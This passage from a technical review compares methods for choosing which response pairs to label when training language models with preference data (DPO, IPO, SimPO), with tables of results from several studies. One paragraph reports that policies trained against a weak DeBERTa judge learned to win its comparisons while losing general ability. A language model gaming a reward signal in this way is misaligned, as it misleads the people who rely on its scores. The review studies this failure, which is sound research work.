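The tie option adds the most information on pairs with larger reward gaps, because how rarely people call such a pair equal indicates the size of its gap. This reduces the advantage of near-ties, so there is less reason to rely on them in a design.

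These figures assume that every annotator uses the same known threshold. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of them may have declared ties to avoid difficult choices. Bıyık and colleagues show how to estimate δ separately for each person, which would account for different thresholds but not for a lack of effort.

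Assigning close pairs to the most reliable annotators requires no extra labels. Ahadi and colleagues prove that this minimises the largest expected noise on any item. It also fits Liu and colleagues' result that more rational annotators are more informative on close pairs.

The simplest remedy is to skip any pair whose predicted gap is below some minimum. In the first table, pairs at a minimum gap of 1 give 21% less information than exact ties of the same length if no labels flip, and a third less if 20% of labels flip on every pair. If flips concentrate on ties, as in the last column, they give six times as much. A small minimum therefore protects a developer who does not know how the noise behaves, at little loss of information. The design should apply it only once the reward model has enough labels to predict gaps reasonably well, because an early fit may wrongly predict small gaps and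 exclude useful pairs.

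## Experiments that score the trained language model

Developers buy preference labels to get a language model that gives better responses, but a more accurate reward model does not always lead to one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that a Skywork reward model scored 84% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models tell good responses from bad, while a large Qwen model acting as a judge scored 74%. But in early experiments, labels from the Skywork model produced considerably worse language models, so the project used the Qwen judge.

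Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two responses in the right order, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the reward gap. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Razin and colleagues in which reward variance mattered more than accuracy. During training, the policy also generates new responses and may drift towards ones that the reward model overrates and no annotator has compared.

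Under DPO, the labelled pairs are themselves the training examples. In the linear case, a training step on one pair moves the policy's weights, averaged over the possible labels, in proportion to

β(p − p̂)z,

where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response and p̂ is the probability that the policy currently predicts. Before training, p̂ is 1/2 for every pair. A label on an exact tie then moves the weights in a random direction, and the average is zero. A label on a pair with a reward gap of 3 moves them by 0.45βz on average, towards the better response.

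For the same z, Fisher information ranks these two pairs in the opposite order, because it measures how precisely the labels would determine θ if training continued to the best fit. A short training run may stop well before that, in which case a pair whose winner is obvious in advance can be a good training example even though its label carries almost no information.

### A design aimed at the policy

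Han and colleagues first tested their policy-weighted criterion in simulations that match their theory, where they could compute how far a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best one. One simulation had 12 features and 200 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, giving 24,000 pairs. At every budget, their design had the smallest average shortfall, 4–44% below that of Dope, the D-optimal method, and 58–61% below that of *ActiveDPO* restricted to a single batch. In their theory, the shortfall falls like 1/n with n labels, so these figures are also roughly the percentages of labels saved. The comparison with Dope is more informative because the single-batch restriction prevents *ActiveDPO* from updating its reward estimate between queries.

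Other simulations compared the plug-in design, which uses the starting model's parameters, with two simple rules. Sampling uniformly from the listed responses required more labels than the design. Sampling in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did much worse, and in the simplest setting it barely improved as the budget grew. This second rule is closer to ordinary practice, where a language model generates the two responses to be compared and so samples them according to its probabilities. Uniform sampling gave equal chances to responses that the starting model would almost never write.

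In a test on real text, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one version, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting pairs. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. They measured the trained policy's average reward and its distance from the starting model at seven values of β. The designed pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance in both versions, over 30 independent runs of the first and 80 of the second.

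The baseline was the first 175 pairs in the pool, or the first two responses to each prompt. The program sampled the prompts and responses afresh for each run, so these baselines should behave much like uniform sampling. GPT-2-large has 1,280 features and 175 labels can measure at most 175 directions, so the theorems do not cover this setting. The experiment therefore supports the criterion as a practical heuristic.

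The test on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is harder to interpret. It used Pythia-2.8B and the dataset's 160,800 recorded pairs, with the features reduced to 128. At budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 pairs, Han and colleagues trained one policy on pairs drawn from their design and another on the same number of arbitrary pairs. GPT-4.1 compared each policy's responses to 500 test prompts with the dataset's human-preferred responses. The policy trained on the design's pairs had the higher win rate at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures.

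Here the arbitrary pairs were the first ones in the dataset, which combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. If the file stores the two kinds in separate blocks, its first half has a different mix from the whole. The design also could not differ much from a random draw, because an optimal design with 128 features needs at most about 8,300 distinct pairs. The program never drew the same pair twice, so about nine tenths of the 80,400 pairs had to come from outside such a design. Much of the advantage may therefore come from drawing on the whole dataset, which uniform sampling would also do.

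### Nine rules on a pool of 30 models

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 open-weight language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters each write a response to about 60,000 prompts, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt. A selection rule picks one of these pairs for each prompt. The judge, Qwen3-235B, scores each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

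After every 64 prompts, the program retrains an ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen features. Their average prediction is the estimated reward of a response, and their disagreement sets the width of the confidence interval around that estimate. Five of the nine rules use these intervals.

The experimenters then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's pairs in two ways. They used DPO to train a language model, which they scored on maths problems, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses. They also trained a reward model in the ordinary way and scored it on RewardBench 2. The table gives the gains over the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's average scores for the winning and losing responses.

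| Rule | Pair it picks | Winner's score | Loser's score | Downstream gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, after the judge scores them all | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
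| DeltaQwen | One response from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest interval for its win probability | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that are both likely to be the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its toughest rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | A response likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
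| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The experimenters concluded from repeated runs that a difference is real if it is at least 0.008 downstream or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. By that standard, DeltaUCB beat random selection on both. InfoMax did worse than random selection downstream, and its lead of 0.019 on RewardBench 2 was just below the threshold. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outscored those trained on 60,000 randomly selected pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to level off.

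The table probably overstates the lead of DeltaUCB and DRTS over random selection on RewardBench 2. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, DeltaUCB averaged +0.282 and DRTS +0.277, almost the same as the single figure of +0.278 for random selection. The best settings for reward modelling differed from those for DPO, so the repeats may have used settings that suited only one of the two. Downstream, DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 and DRTS +0.114, still more than twice the figure for random selection.

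DeltaUCB's downstream lead over random selection is also uneven. About two thirds of the lead in the table comes from AlpacaEval 2, and most of the rest from the truthfulness test. DeltaUCB gained 0.016 more than random selection on maths problems and 0.003 less on instruction following. A developer who mainly cares about maths would see little benefit from using DeltaUCB to choose pairs.

### Why pairs with large gaps won

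The four rules with the widest gaps between the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair also had the four highest downstream averages. DTS and MaxMinLCB come from the problem of finding the best response, and they find excellent responses but compare each with one that is nearly as good. The judge would give the same answer if run again, but a small error in its scoring can decide the winner when two responses score 4.86 and 4.68. A comparison between responses that score 4.71 and 2.11 almost certainly moves the policy towards the better one.

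DeltaQwen assumes that the response from the model with 32 billion parameters is better than the one from the model with 0.6 billion, so it needs no labels. It had the highest downstream average even though its reward model was by far the worst. The value of its pairs for DPO must come from the contrast between the responses, since no annotator supplied any new information. An optimal design would assign these pairs a low value, because its criterion measures only the information that their labels provide about θ.

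InfoMax looks most like an optimal design, but its poor downstream result is weak evidence of how an optimal design would perform. Its confidence interval for a pair adds up the uncertainties of the two individual rewards. When a pair consists of two near-copies of an unusual response, the ensemble disagrees about how good each one is, so InfoMax treats the pair as highly uncertain even though the two rewards must be almost the same. The pair's z is close to zero, so a design based on Fisher information would score it near zero. InfoMax also picked small, older models unusually often, because the quality of their responses was hard to predict.

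Large-gap rules need a rough estimate of which responses are good before they can find large gaps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the frozen features come from a Skywork reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data. In a specialised field with no such model, DRTS and DeltaUCB would start with much less reliable predictions.

### An early rule for DPO and a later test of it

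Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, also favoured large predicted gaps, but did so to find pairs that the policy ranks confidently and wrongly. If the policy gives the first response a 95% chance of winning and the annotator would choose it only 5% of the time, a training step moves the weights by 0.9βz on average. If the policy is confident and right, the step is close to zero, so the rule works only while the policy makes many confident mistakes.

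Their full method first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, which is high when the policy could answer in many different ways, and keeps the top ones. It then generates two responses to each remaining prompt and selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. DPO defines a response's implicit reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. After each batch of 128 labels, the method retrains the policy from the starting model on all the labels so far.

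Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 as the annotator and ran each experiment with nine seeds. The models had about 800 million parameters. They measured the win rate against the starting model's reviews for film reviews, and against human-written summaries for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
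| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The rules did equally well after the first batch because the policy was still the starting model when that batch was chosen, so every implicit reward was zero and the gap stage had nothing to rank. On film reviews, the two-stage rule did slightly better than random selection with about a third fewer labels (512 rather than 768). The selected batches contained many confident mistakes, as Muldrew and colleagues had hoped.

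Two years later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested the two-stage rule on stronger models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and used online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new responses for the annotator to compare. The annotators were three reward models of different quality and several versions of GPT-5. Each trained policy received two scores, its win rate against the starting model and its change in accuracy on standard benchmarks.

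The active rule had no consistent advantage over random selection. For Qwen3-1.7B with the Skywork reward model as judge, both had win rates of 50–60% that did not differ significantly. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the active rule did worse. A cycle of selecting queries and updating the policy also took about 20 times as long with the active rule as with random selection.

High win rates could also be misleading. When DeBERTa, the weakest judge, supplied the labels, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa, but their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. These policies had learned to produce responses that DeBERTa scored highly while losing general ability, so the win rate alone would have made them look successful.

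The active rule did seem to prevent some of these collapses. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B under random selection lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy when the judge was Beaver, a safety model, and 12.4 points when it was DeBERTa. Under the active rule, it gained 0.1 points with Beaver and lost 0.4 with DeBERTa. But the standard deviations under random selection were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so the averages reflect a few runs that collapsed, and a few different seeds could change them a lot. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B showed much smaller differences.

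*Random Is Hard to Beat* is evidence against this one active rule, which has little in common with an optimal design. The entropy stage measures how varied the responses are, but varied responses can all be equally good. It also favours long responses, because it sums the log-probabilities of all the words. A 200-word response averaging 0.5 per word scores 100, while a much less predictable 20-word response averaging 2 per word scores 40. The second stage favours pairs whose outcome is nearly certain under the policy, for which p(1 − p) is small. Neither stage uses z or tracks which directions earlier labels have covered, so a batch can contain many near-duplicates.

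### Selecting prompts by preference variance

Guo and colleagues select prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, they generate five responses and use an existing reward model to predict, for every pair, the probability p that one response is preferred to the other. The prompt's preference variance is the average of (p − 1/2)² over these pairs. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" has low preference variance because all the answers are about equally good.

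This criterion is the exact opposite of the label-variance factor in the Fisher information. Since

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²,

the prompts with the highest preference variance are the ones with the lowest average p(1 − p). The two approaches may still agree on some prompts, because responses that differ greatly in reward usually have long feature differences too.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. A prompt with almost no preference variance therefore cannot change the policy much. The bound is weak for other prompts, since reducing the variance by a factor of eight only halves the bound. Because it is an upper bound, it also does not show that prompts with high variance produce large gradients.

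They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on two datasets, using either the half of the prompts with the highest variance or a random half. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, were 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher with the high-variance half. In both halves, each prompt's training pair was the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest, so even the random half had large score gaps. The result therefore suggests a small further gain from skipping prompts whose best and worst responses score similarly.

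In Guo and colleagues' most striking result, training on the top 10% of prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for training on all of them. They did not train on a random 10%, which would have been a stronger control. The model trained on all the prompts reached its highest score about 64% of the way through training and then stopped improving, so a random 10% might have done nearly as well. They also describe the UltraFeedback labels as human annotations, although a language model produced them.

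### Adding labels from the model itself

In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) combine selected labels with labels the model produces itself. They train models on mathematics and physics problems, where each answer is right or wrong. The model answers every problem eight times, and the program pairs a response that gives the most common answer with one that gives the least common. If the eight answers mostly agree, the program usually assumes that the common answer is right and trains on the pair without asking anyone for a label.

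In each round, an annotator (GPT-5 with access to the correct answers) checks 300 pairs. Some come from the problems on which the answers agree least. Others come from problems with high agreement that look unlike any the model has already solved correctly, because the model may be repeating the same mistake. The model also writes new problems similar to ones it can solve and trains on them.

After four rounds, Llama3-8B solved 43.6% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 34.6% under random selection. An ablation shows how much of this 9-point difference came from the selection of labels.

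| Test, Llama3-8B | Random labels | Selected labels only | Selected labels plus the model's own labels and problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WebInstruct | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |

On GSM8K, better selection accounts for about 2 of the 9 points, and the rest came from extra training data that the random baseline did not receive. On the harder MATH problems, better selection made no difference. Giving random selection the same extra data would show whether the choice of labels still matters once the model can label most problems itself.

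Xu and colleagues also tested rules that they attribute to Muldrew and colleagues. The version that combines entropy with predicted preferences beat random selection in five of six settings after four rounds, by up to 8 points. This seems to contradict *Random Is Hard to Beat*, but the rules may differ. Xu and colleagues describe their rule as choosing pairs on which the model has low confidence, whereas the original rule chooses pairs with the largest predicted gaps. If their code follows that description, then a form of uncertainty sampling succeeded on problems where the annotator knows the right answer.

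### Why the results differ

Differences between the candidate pools explain much of the conflict. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* applied DRTS to responses from all 30 models, the downstream gain was 0.112. The gain was 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest models, and 0.017 with only the 15 largest, which is less than random selection achieved on the full pool. A rule that selects pairs with large quality gaps cannot work well if all the responses are similarly good. The online experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat* took every response from a single policy, so their responses probably differed far less in quality.

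The training method matters at least as much. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also trained language models on the same sets of pairs using IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO with different loss functions.

| Rule | Downstream gain, DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
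| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

DeltaUCB's lead over random selection was 0.074 under DPO, but only 0.003 under IPO and 0.009 under SimPO. The IPO and SimPO leads were smaller than the standard deviations between training seeds, which were 0.011 and 0.015 respectively. DRTS kept a clear lead only under IPO. SimPO with random pairs did better than DPO with any selection rule, so a developer could gain more by changing the training method than by selecting pairs.

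How effective a selection rule appears depends on the baseline. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, *Random Is Hard to Beat* and Muldrew et al. all compared their rules with random pairs from the same pool at equal label budgets. The Anthropic test by Han et al. and the 10% experiment by Guo et al. did not, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how many labels were saved.

The rules are also designed for different goals. Among these studies, only Han and colleagues chose pairs with an information matrix, so the success of DeltaUCB and the failure of the two-stage rule are only indirect evidence about optimal design. A D-optimal rule based on the last layer did well for reward models in simulation, and comparing it with the nine rules on the 30-model pool would give more direct evidence.

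Reward models or language models supplied almost all the labels in these experiments, except in the Anthropic test, which reused people's recorded choices. An automated judge that scores each response separately doesn't make careless mistakes on close pairs, so its results may understate how much avoiding near-ties helps when people supply the labels.

When automated labels cost a fraction of a cent each, it is also hard to justify a selection step that makes each cycle 20 times as long. An increase from one minute with random selection to 20 minutes with the active rule would matter much less to a hospital that pays doctors to label each batch. The time added also depends on the rule. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generating the responses took about 600 hours of GPU time and scoring all of them took another 600, while the selection loop took 32.
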